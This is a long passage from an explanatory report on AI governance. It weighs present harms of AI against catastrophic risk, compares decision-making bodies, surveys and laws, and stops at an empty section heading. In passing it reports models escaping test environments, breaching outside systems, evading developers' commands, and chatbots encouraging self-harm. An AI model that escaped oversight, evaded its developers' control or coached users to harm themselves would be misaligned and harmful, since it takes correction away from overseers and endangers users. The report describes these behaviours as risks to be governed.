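If the original estimate is right, the best plan is to spend $8 billion on the catastrophe programme and $2 billion on the hospitals, which saves an expected 34,500 lives, slightly more than the catastrophe programme alone. If the catastrophe programme is 17 times less effective than estimated, the best split is $4 billion for it and $6 billion for the hospitals. That saves about 3,450 lives, whereas either programme alone would save about 2,000. Dividing the money therefore helps most when the two programmes would save similar numbers of lives on their own.

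By the same reasoning, officials must also consider alternatives to the two proposals. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria. At that price, $10 billion would save 2 million lives, compared with 34,000 in the original comparison. The price would rise long before $10 billion was spent, and a national government may have stronger duties to its own citizens. But someone who supports the catastrophe programme only because it saves the most lives per dollar has to explain why the money should not go to malaria.

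Marginal reasoning depends on knowing how much each payment would achieve. Hospitals can count misdiagnoses before and after a repair, but nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen, so officials may favour the hospitals just because their results are easier to see. Partial funding can also be useless, since half the money for a secure laboratory might pay for the building but not the locks.

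Officials can sometimes improve the estimates before spending most of the money. Suppose there is an even chance that the catastrophe programme works as promised, saving 34,000 lives in expectation, or does nothing. Without more information they should fund it, because it would save an expected 17,000 lives while the hospital programme would save 2,000. If a study could show whether the catastrophe programme works, they could fund it if it did and the hospitals if it did not, which would save an average of (34,000 + 2,000) / 2 = 18,000 lives. The study would therefore save 1,000 more lives on average, half as many as the whole hospital programme. Real studies are less conclusive, but they could at least test whether the proposed controls work on existing AI systems.

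The table applies each rule to the original choice between the two programmes.

| Rule | What it recommends | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Both programmes if the money can be found, otherwise the catastrophe programme | The true reduction in risk is more than about 6 in a million |
| Longtermism | The catastrophe programme, by a very wide margin | Future people count fully, and humanity has some chance of a long and safe future |
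| Ignoring very small probabilities | The catastrophe programme if the threshold is below 1 in 10,000, otherwise the hospital programme | Someone can justify the threshold and the way officials group projects |
| Strict precaution | No clear answer, since either choice leaves some people in danger | Officials can find an option that is safe for everyone |
| Worst case within a range of probabilities | The catastrophe programme if officials doubt the size of the danger, the hospital programme if they doubt the remedy | The range contains only plausible probabilities |
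| Price's low bar | Investigate the catastrophe before rejecting the programme | The people giving the warning have relevant expertise |
| Duty to identifiable victims | The hospital programme | Many small claims cannot outweigh one person's claim to life |
| Priority for the worst off | The catastrophe programme, unless the patients are much worse off than other citizens | The patients' lives get less than 17 times the usual weight |
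| Responsibility for harm | The hospital programme | The government is causing the misdiagnoses and has no comparable part in creating the larger risk |
| Marginal reasoning | Most of the money to the catastrophe programme and some to the hospitals | Officials can estimate what each extra payment would achieve |

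## Who bears the risks, and who should set the priorities?

Whoever applies a rule for weighing catastrophe against present harms has to judge which probabilities are plausible and whose claims come first. Executives and researchers at a handful of AI companies now make many of these judgements themselves. The public lives with the results, and the Delphi panel rated it as highly vulnerable to AI's harms but assigned it little responsibility for preventing them.

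### The argument from power

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often the people building it. Their warnings make them look like reluctant but indispensable guardians, and help to justify huge investment under light regulation. Nobody slows down, because each company can say that a less careful rival would otherwise build superintelligence first. Meanwhile, few people listen to warehouse workers whose handheld devices dictate their movements, or to the low-paid moderators who view images of child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them.

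O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way when it conflicts with profit. The episode does show that a board may be unable to restrain its company, but that should worry people who fear superintelligence at least as much as it worries their critics.

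In 2024, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the ideas of seven movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, drive the race to build AGI. They group these movements under the acronym TESCREAL and trace their ideas back to twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, the project of using technology to improve human beings. Gebru's institute, DAIR, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups.

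This history cannot show whether the danger is real, because a claim with disreputable origins can still be true. The paper's argument about testing does not depend on it. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. As Zanotti and colleagues also observed, nobody can list such a system's uses in advance. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a defined purpose. People who fear extinction have good reason to agree.

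O'Sullivan also says that political energy goes mainly to speculative future systems, but most of the AI laws that American states passed in 2025 dealt with existing uses. His point about whose views are heard is better supported, as the complaints about Britain's 2023 summit showed.

### What a speaker's interest proves

Many people who warn of catastrophe do not profit from AI. Yoshua Bengio is a professor in Montreal, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Jacob Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic. They may have other interests, since warnings can bring a researcher grants and fame, although criticizing the warnings can do the same.

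Even a self-interested warning can be true. Suppose an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, because warnings attract investors. Her warning is then no evidence either way, so listeners should neither raise nor lower their estimate of the risk because of it.

Although the argument from power is a poor reason to dismiss the danger, it is a good reason not to leave decisions about it to AI companies. A judge who owns shares in a company must withdraw from a case about it, even if she would have ruled correctly. An AI company has a similar conflict when it judges whether its own model is safe enough to release. Financial interests can even affect how terms are defined. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

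### Risk without consent

AI developers don't have the agreement of the people they may put at risk, whereas a surgeon needs a patient's agreement even for an operation that will probably help. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees builds a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Nearly all of the risk falls on people outside the company, since only five of the roughly 8.3 million expected deaths would be employees.

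A strict rule against imposing risks without consent would forbid almost everything, including driving, since every driver puts pedestrians in slight danger. It would also let one person veto a technology that might save millions of people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a more workable standard, under which people may impose a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving roughly meets this standard, because most people endangered by cars also benefit from roads and can vote for speed limits.

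Advanced AI could pass this test too, if the people at risk shared the benefits and had some control over the danger. At present, a farmer in Nigeria would die if humanity went extinct, as would a shareholder in San Francisco, but the farmer receives far less of the profit and has no vote in American elections. Present harms can also fail the test. Robert Williams gained nothing from the facial recognition program that led to his arrest, and nobody had asked him whether the police could use it.

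The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. This goes well beyond the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from 2023, which asked the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority.

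The new statement had more than 700 signatories when it appeared on 22 October 2025, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They include Hinton, Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement but were not among the first to sign this one. Tens of thousands of people have since added their names. The list shows that the concern crosses political lines and extends well beyond the industry, but people who choose to sign a petition are not a representative sample of the public.

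Both conditions are vague. The statement does not specify how large a majority must agree, in which countries, or who would ask them. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas Hardin's press release for the institute uses "most". AI that proves famous conjectures but struggles with open-ended work is much closer to the press release's definition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. But the second condition also requires public support, so developers would have to wait if the public did not want a system, even if scientists agreed it was safe.

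### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They argue that the companies violate California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems.

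Private plaintiffs under that law must already have lost money or property, so the possibility of human extinction is not enough. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case is plausible. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the companies acted unlawfully or unfairly, and persuade a judge that such a sweeping order was justified.

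The complaint uses the companies' own warnings against them, including Elon Musk's remarks about the destruction of civilisation. O'Sullivan and Gebru think such warnings help companies avoid accountability, but in this case the warnings could help hold them accountable.

Other lawsuits combine present harms with future ones. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight more states sued, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are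 aligned with human values.

Courts can hear people whom legislators have ignored, but a judge hears only the parties and their witnesses. An order from one California court would affect billions of people who had no more say in it than in the companies' plans.

### What people say they want

Surveys can reach people who never sign petitions or sue anyone. The table shows shortened questions from four surveys. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the first, an AP-NORC poll. Pew Research Center ran the second and third, and GZERO Media (2026) describes the fourth, by the British firm Public First.

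| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, United States, autumn 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or at about the right speed? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew, United States, June 2026 | Are you more concerned or more excited about the increased use of AI in daily life? | More concerned 52%, equally both 37%, more excited 9% |
| Pew, 25 countries, spring 2025 | The same | More concerned 34% (median country) |
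| Public First, 15 countries, June 2026 | What are your top concerns for the next five years? | Just over a third included AI development |

Most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to a September 2026 poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* A Future of Life Institute poll of Americans found that 64 per cent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took the second figure to mean that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of a race, including anyone who was unsure.

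Americans want protection from both kinds of harm. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. But respondents could call every goal important, so the poll does not show which goals they would give up for others. Asking them to divide a fixed budget among the goals would be more informative.

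In CARMA's survey of 19 markets, more people called fraud serious than any other AI risk, but many also named AI beyond human oversight. People can evidently worry about both, as the experiments with news headlines also suggested.

Opinion differs greatly between countries. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that in Pew's 2025 survey, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 19 per cent of Indians and 16 per cent of South Koreans. Poverty or unfamiliarity with AI cannot fully explain low concern, since South Korea is rich and technologically advanced. Public First included India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam in its polling, but an average across 15 countries can hide large differences between, for example, Nigerians and Germans. There is still little evidence from lower-income countries, and a worldwide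 policy based on American polls would ignore the views of most of the people it affected.

### Should people hand decisions to AI?

Some people inside the industry think superintelligent AI should eventually make some of these decisions itself. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. The reasoning is that once AI can prevent deaths better than people can, refusing to let it do so means more people die. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

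Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, objected to a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called the idea of a gradual handover terrible. Amodei replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it.

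Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but not for every task. A program that ranks patients for liver transplants completes a task and also decides who lives. It may be more useful to ask whether people can understand a decision, appeal it and reverse it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that people will lose this ability without choosing to, because finance, politics and science will become too complicated for anyone to follow.

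Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of praising human control without changing their products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that at his own company, Anthropic, the AI model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the codebase in September. Amodei accepts that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors, but did not say where to set them. As long as companies set these limits themselves, the public has no direct say in them.

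### Who can speak for future people?

Most of the people who would never get to live if humanity went extinct have not been born, so they cannot answer a survey. Some countries have appointed officials to represent them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations, but cannot overrule those decisions. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and let it lapse after one term, partly because members disliked the commissioner's interference in their work.

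Future people cannot remove a representative who misjudges what they want, as voters can, so one advocate can say they would want safety above all and another that they would want cures as soon as possible. The safest assumption is that they would want to exist and to be free to change the institutions they inherit. That is a reason to avoid extinction and permanent disempowerment, but it does not determine how much people today should give up to avoid them.

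Living people can also try to take the point of view of future people. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as if they lived in 2060. These residents proposed more ambitious long-term projects than those who planned as themselves.

An expert body whose members served for decades could plan without regard to the next election, but it could also disregard what voters want. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should grant independence only to bodies with a clear goal that the public can monitor. A central bank with a 2 per cent inflation target meets this standard. A body responsible for preventing extinction would not, because every year without a catastrophe would look like a success even if the body had done nothing. It could meet the standard if its job were narrower, such as running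 specified tests on new AI models and publishing the results.

### Assemblies, legislatures and agencies

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot, like jurors, hear evidence and make recommendations. O'Sullivan wants such assemblies to have real authority over contentious uses of AI, such as facial recognition and predictive policing. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. But politicians can ignore an assembly. The French government weakened or dropped many of the 149 proposals on climate change that an assembly produced in 2020.

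Random selection brings in people who rarely take part in politics, but it can miss small groups. If one person in 100 has suffered a wrongful decision by an AI system, an assembly of 100 people has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Organisers can call victims as witnesses, but they also choose the expert witnesses and can influence the result that way.

Legislatures can pass laws and move money between hospitals and AI safety, and voters can remove their members. But when Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US elected officials (524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023) for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, though a majority supported government regulation of it. National legislators in 2026 may know more. Elections are also an imprecise way to express a view on AI,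 and in the AP-NORC poll few Americans thought either main party was better at handling it.

Specialist agencies have the expertise to examine a product in detail. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, of the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety, which spared the country most of the birth defects the drug caused elsewhere. But agencies can rely too much on the companies they regulate. American aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would face the same temptation, because much of the expertise is inside the AI companies.

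These strengths suit different decisions.

| Decision | Who could make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much danger is acceptable in return for faster medical progress? | An assembly advises and the legislature decides | The choice depends on values, and voters need someone to hold responsible |
| How should a government divide money between present harms and catastrophe? | The legislature | It controls the whole budget |
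| Could a new model help someone to build a weapon? | An agency | The answer requires technical tests and secret information |
| Should a city's police use facial recognition? | A local assembly or council | The people affected live there |

The first decision is the hardest to assign, because the danger crosses borders and all these bodies are national or local. An assembly in Washington could invite witnesses from Lagos or Delhi, but only an agreement between governments could give Nigerians and Indians a share in the decision.

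## Can the same policies address both kinds of risk, and where must governments choose?

The main measures governments can use to manage AI risks are incident reporting, independent audits, liability, tests before release and limits on development. Reporting and audits can reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. Liability works best when a victim can go to court. Tests before release and limits on development do the most to reduce the largest dangers. Governments have to choose among these measures when they conflict or need the same staff.

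### What each measure can do

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. A similar system for AI could help address both present harms and large-scale risks. A hospital that reported a misdiagnosis by an AI program would warn others using it, and a laboratory that reported a model's attempt to escape its test environment would warn other laboratories. But the law has to require both kinds of report. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers unauthorised tampering, an actual catastrophe, loss of control and deliberate evasion of safeguards, a list that does not include wrongful arrests like Robert Williams's.

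Audits have worked well against some present harms. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested the companies' programs, the gap had shrunk greatly. Outsiders could do this work with photographs and ordinary access to the products. An auditor looking for catastrophic risks needs much more, including the company's security records and internal test results.

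The reliability of both kinds of audit depends on who pays the auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues had some factories' pollution auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, instead of letting the factories choose and pay them. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. AI companies that hire their own auditors create the same conflict of interest.

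Liability helps people who can show that someone harmed them. Williams sued Detroit, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based on a facial recognition match alone. The settlement also protects people whom the program might misidentify later.

Liability deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds what it could pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. To set those damages, judges would have to estimate how close each accident came to catastrophe.

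Tests before release are most useful for dangers too serious to discover through use, such as a model's ability to help design a pathogen. They are less informative about harms that depend on where people use a system. A diagnostic program may pass its tests and still fail in a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test data.

Some dangers also arise before release. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was still in development at the time. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also describes incidents at Anthropic in which badly configured tests let models reach and affect outside systems. SB 53 partly covers this period. Large developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally to the state, according to the bill's text, published by the law firm Sidley.

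Governments could limit AI development by capping the computing power used in training, pausing development, or banning certain systems. These limits offer the most direct protection against superintelligence because they aim to stop it from being built. They might also slow job losses and the construction of data centres. But they don't help people already harmed by existing systems, and they may delay medical advances. To address present harms, governments more often need to limit how AI is used, for example by banning police facial recognition.

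### Where the measures conflict

A company has less reason to report a mistake if victims can use the report against it in court. NASA avoids this problem by removing names from pilots' reports, and SB 53 exempts certain reports from California's Public Records Act. But secrecy can stop victims from learning that a program has treated many other people in the same way. Officials could keep near misses confidential and disclose incidents that harmed someone, though companies would then have a reason to describe harm as a near miss.

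Governments face a harder choice over open release. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download and run the model. Researchers can examine it for bias without the company's permission, a clinic can use it without sending patients' records elsewhere, and firms in poorer countries depend less on a few American suppliers. But users can also remove its safeguards, and the company cannot withdraw the copies if later tests reveal a danger.

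Concern for present harms can favour restricting open models. People have used open image models to make sexual pictures of children and of adults who never consented, and the developers cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded. Among people concerned with large-scale risks, those who fear a permanent concentration of power have a reason to support open release, even if those who fear engineered pandemics oppose it. A sensible compromise is to restrict models that tests show could help cause mass deaths and allow most others to be released openly, but this depends on tests that can find the danger beforehand.

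Small agencies also have to choose how to use their staff. A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, recorded about 4,600 AI incidents and hazards in news reports in 2025, according to the World Internet Conference. If an official needed two days to check each one, checking them all would take 9,200 days, or a year's work for about 42 people. An agency with 50 staff would have eight left to test the most advanced models. It could check only a sample of the reports, but then it might miss the first signs of a new kind of fraud. Someone who can test whether a model gives help with weapons may also know little about employment discrimination, so managers can't simply move staff between the two jobs.

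### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to treat the two sets of concerns as disconnected. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a way for people focused on near-term and long-term concerns to cooperate even if they never settle their differences. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a rule while disagreeing about what justifies it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. The method suits urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon.

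Stix and Maas suggest four areas for AI:

- Researchers could agree on when to withhold work that others might misuse. Some would have today's fraud and misinformation in mind, and others the release of much more powerful systems.
- Both groups could support international rules on military AI, where they have already worked together for years.
- Measures against AI-made disinformation protect current elections and also a society's ability to recognise and respond to later dangers.
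- Limits on hidden manipulation protect people's privacy and independence now. They may also prevent a future government from using AI to fix its own values in place permanently.

Two historical cases compared by Stix and Maas give the proposal some support. In 2003, a public quarrel over nanotechnology reduced a complicated subject to two hostile camps. By contrast, the scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting ballistic missile defences agreed on concrete policies and kept in touch with officials and Soviet colleagues. But the United States left the treaty in 2002, so even a successful agreement may not last.

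Stix and Maas acknowledge this weakness. People who agree on a policy without discussing their reasons may not know when their agreement will break down. Agreeing quickly on one policy may also end a conversation that would have led to a better policy. The worst result would be a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", that commits nobody to anything. They therefore want agreements to specify actions, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

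People focused on present harms and people focused on superintelligence can both support a law that gives independent auditors access to AI companies and protects them from dismissal. It is harder for them to agree on how auditors with, say, 100 days should divide that time between checking for discrimination and checking for loss of control. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that they take both short- and long-term risks seriously but think extreme claims about superintelligence undermine effective regulation. Critics with this view could support the auditors' powers but oppose how the auditors divide their time.

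Companies already manage risks of very different sizes together. For each one, they decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it (usually to an insurer) or stop the activity that causes it. Governments could list the risks of AI and make the same decisions, and including extinction would not mean accepting that it is likely. But nobody can transfer the risk of extinction to an insurer, and critics such as Gebru might refuse to help write the list because they object to the political effects of discussing extinction at all.

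Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, go further and want to merge the two fields. They define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and reject definitions that confine it to future catastrophes. Their main reason is that the same technical work often applies to both fields. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained similar material. They also fear that a narrow definition excludes useful experts from policy discussions and lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They want AI companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and researchers in both fields to publish in the same places.

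One worry is that a merged field would neglect rare, extreme risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work, though they doubt it would.

This reply is sound in principle, but it works only if people can compare merits fairly. Funders may prefer work on present harms, even when it does less good, because its results are easier to count. Merging the fields can also favour the rarer danger. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency joined the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. By 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, nearly three-quarters of the department's grant money for emergency workers went to programmes focused on terrorism. A merged field could share researchers, journals and methods while governments kept a minimum budget for each kind of harm.

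### Sorting risks by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published the most detailed recent attempt to put both kinds of risk in one framework. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the study with two Beijing researchers, Qiao Qian and Zeng Yi. Contributors came from universities, international bodies and companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. The study covers the most capable AI models and the agents and robots built on them, but not military uses.

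It sorts risks into five areas. Misuse and crime, false information, and failures in critical systems such as hospitals and banks are already doing substantial damage. Social and structural risks, including those to jobs and education, build up more slowly. Catastrophic and existential risks could have the worst consequences, but the conditions that would trigger them are poorly understood.

The scheme then asks two questions about each situation. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether people could reverse it. The answers lead to one of four responses:

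- **Rapid response** suits urgent harms with fairly local effects. Authorities and companies share reports, stop the harm from spreading, and warn and compensate those affected.
- **Long-term monitoring** suits widespread harms that build up gradually. Officials track them across groups and occupations, and adjust training or teaching before the damage grows.
- **Safeguards before release** suit urgent dangers that could spread widely and be hard to reverse. Developers test for dangerous capabilities, delay release if necessary and keep ways to take over, undo changes or shut the system down.
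- **Routine management** suits less urgent, local problems that people can easily correct. Human review, quality checks and users' complaints are usually enough.

The table applies the scheme to four examples, chosen for illustration.

| Risk | Urgency | Potential consequences | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour: employers hire fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI | Lower, because the change takes years | Widespread | Long-term monitoring |
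| Environmental: one data centre in a rainy region uses more water than planned | Lower, because supplies are plentiful | Local and easy to correct | Routine management |
| Social: a companion chatbot encourages some teenagers to harm themselves | High, because many teenagers are using it now | Severe, but limited to some of its users | Rapid response |
| Loss of control: a very capable model may evade its developer's commands | High, if people would have little time to act | Widespread and perhaps irreversible | Safeguards before release |

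In the labour example, governments could soon need to do more than monitor. The World Internet Conference cites research by the Bank of Korea, which found that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring, which is a reason to keep collecting data. But if young people were losing their best chance of a career, waiting for certainty would also harm them.

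The environmental example is an addition, since none of the five areas covers the environment. The response it calls for would also depend on the facts. A data centre that drained a dry town's only reservoir would need a rapid response, while growth in electricity use across the industry needs long-term monitoring.

The social example shows a weakness in the scheme, which treats a teenager's death as less consequential than a harm that reaches more people, even though the death is irreversible. Acting fast after the first death also doesn't replace testing a chatbot before children use it.

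Loss of control is the hardest risk to place in the scheme. Few such incidents have happened, which suggests low urgency, but a sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, which suggests high urgency. If people instead lost control gradually, through the accumulative pathway, monitoring would be more useful. The scheme has no separate scale for probability and no numerical thresholds, so people who disagree about how AI catastrophes happen will put the same risk in different places. Officials can use the scheme to match a response to a danger, but not to decide how much money to spend on each one.

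The World Internet Conference nonetheless takes quite a strict position on superintelligence. It wants developers to be cautious with research that could lead to superintelligence until they have established that it is safe and controllable. This caution applies to development and use as well as release.

The study also examined how well 24 countries had prepared, using public information up to 31 August 2026 and 22 indicators. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. The figures were lower for the practical measures that both kinds of risk require:

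| Capability | Countries with fairly stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Independent verification of companies' compliance | More than 40% |
| Tests that try to make systems fail or misbehave | Fewer than 40% |
| Sharing warnings and holding joint exercises across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About 25% |
| Defining who is responsible when AI causes harm | About 25% |
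| Controlling what AI systems can do once in use | About 20% |

These percentages are rough because the sample included only 24 countries, 13 of them high-income and just three lower-middle- or low-income. But the gap between writing standards and enforcing them is large enough to matter. The World Internet Conference proposes steps that both sides of the dispute could support: countries would make their safety tests comparable, check whether companies keep their promises, share incident reports, clarify responsibility for agents and open models, and help poorer countries obtain the necessary tools.

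### Where the law draws the line

Laws on the most advanced models have to define the danger they cover. The EU's AI Act calls it "systemic risk", while American state laws call it "catastrophic risk". Both kinds of law use the number of calculations used to train a model as a rough measure of its power.

| Law | Danger | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Duties apply since August 2025 |
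| California SB 53 | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
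| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's | Large developers of the most advanced models | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The European definition is much broader. If one model wrongly rejected millions of qualified job applicants, the harm to their rights could count as a systemic risk in the EU, but it would not meet California's definition. The difference is smaller in practice, because the EU's voluntary code of practice directs companies to focus on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

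California's definition also requires a single incident. The danger must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition fits a decisive catastrophe but leaves out gradual disempowerment, which might never produce one incident large enough to count.

Political bargaining did much to set the exact thresholds. An early analysis for the California Assembly described a draft of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A later Assembly analysis reports that, to answer opponents' concerns, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Large developers must instead publish the extent to which outside evaluators were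 involved in their assessments, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Illinois has since required annual independent audits.

These thresholds limit the burden on small companies, but they can miss small companies whose models are dangerous. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law counts computing used for later modifications as well as the original training. Even so, a small protein-design model built with far fewer than 10^26 operations might help someone make a pathogen. California's technology department can recommend changes to the definitions, but legislators would have to adopt them.

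The states also set different reporting deadlines. California normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. A shorter deadline is more useful when other companies run similar models that could fail next, but early reports will contain more mistakes.

Other laws deal with many present harms. The EU's data protection law has restricted important decisions made entirely by machines since 2018. The AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025, including building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. Its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which for recruitment would last until December 2027 at the latest. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and cover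 products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

In the United States, ordinary discrimination law still applies when an employer uses AI. New York City requires annual bias audits of some hiring software, and Illinois has expressly prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026. California has separate rules for companion chatbots, and federal law covers intimate deepfakes. Lawmakers have mostly addressed present harms and catastrophes in separate statutes. Each danger gets rules that fit it, but people harmed by AI may have to work out which of several laws protects them.

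### China and the international summits

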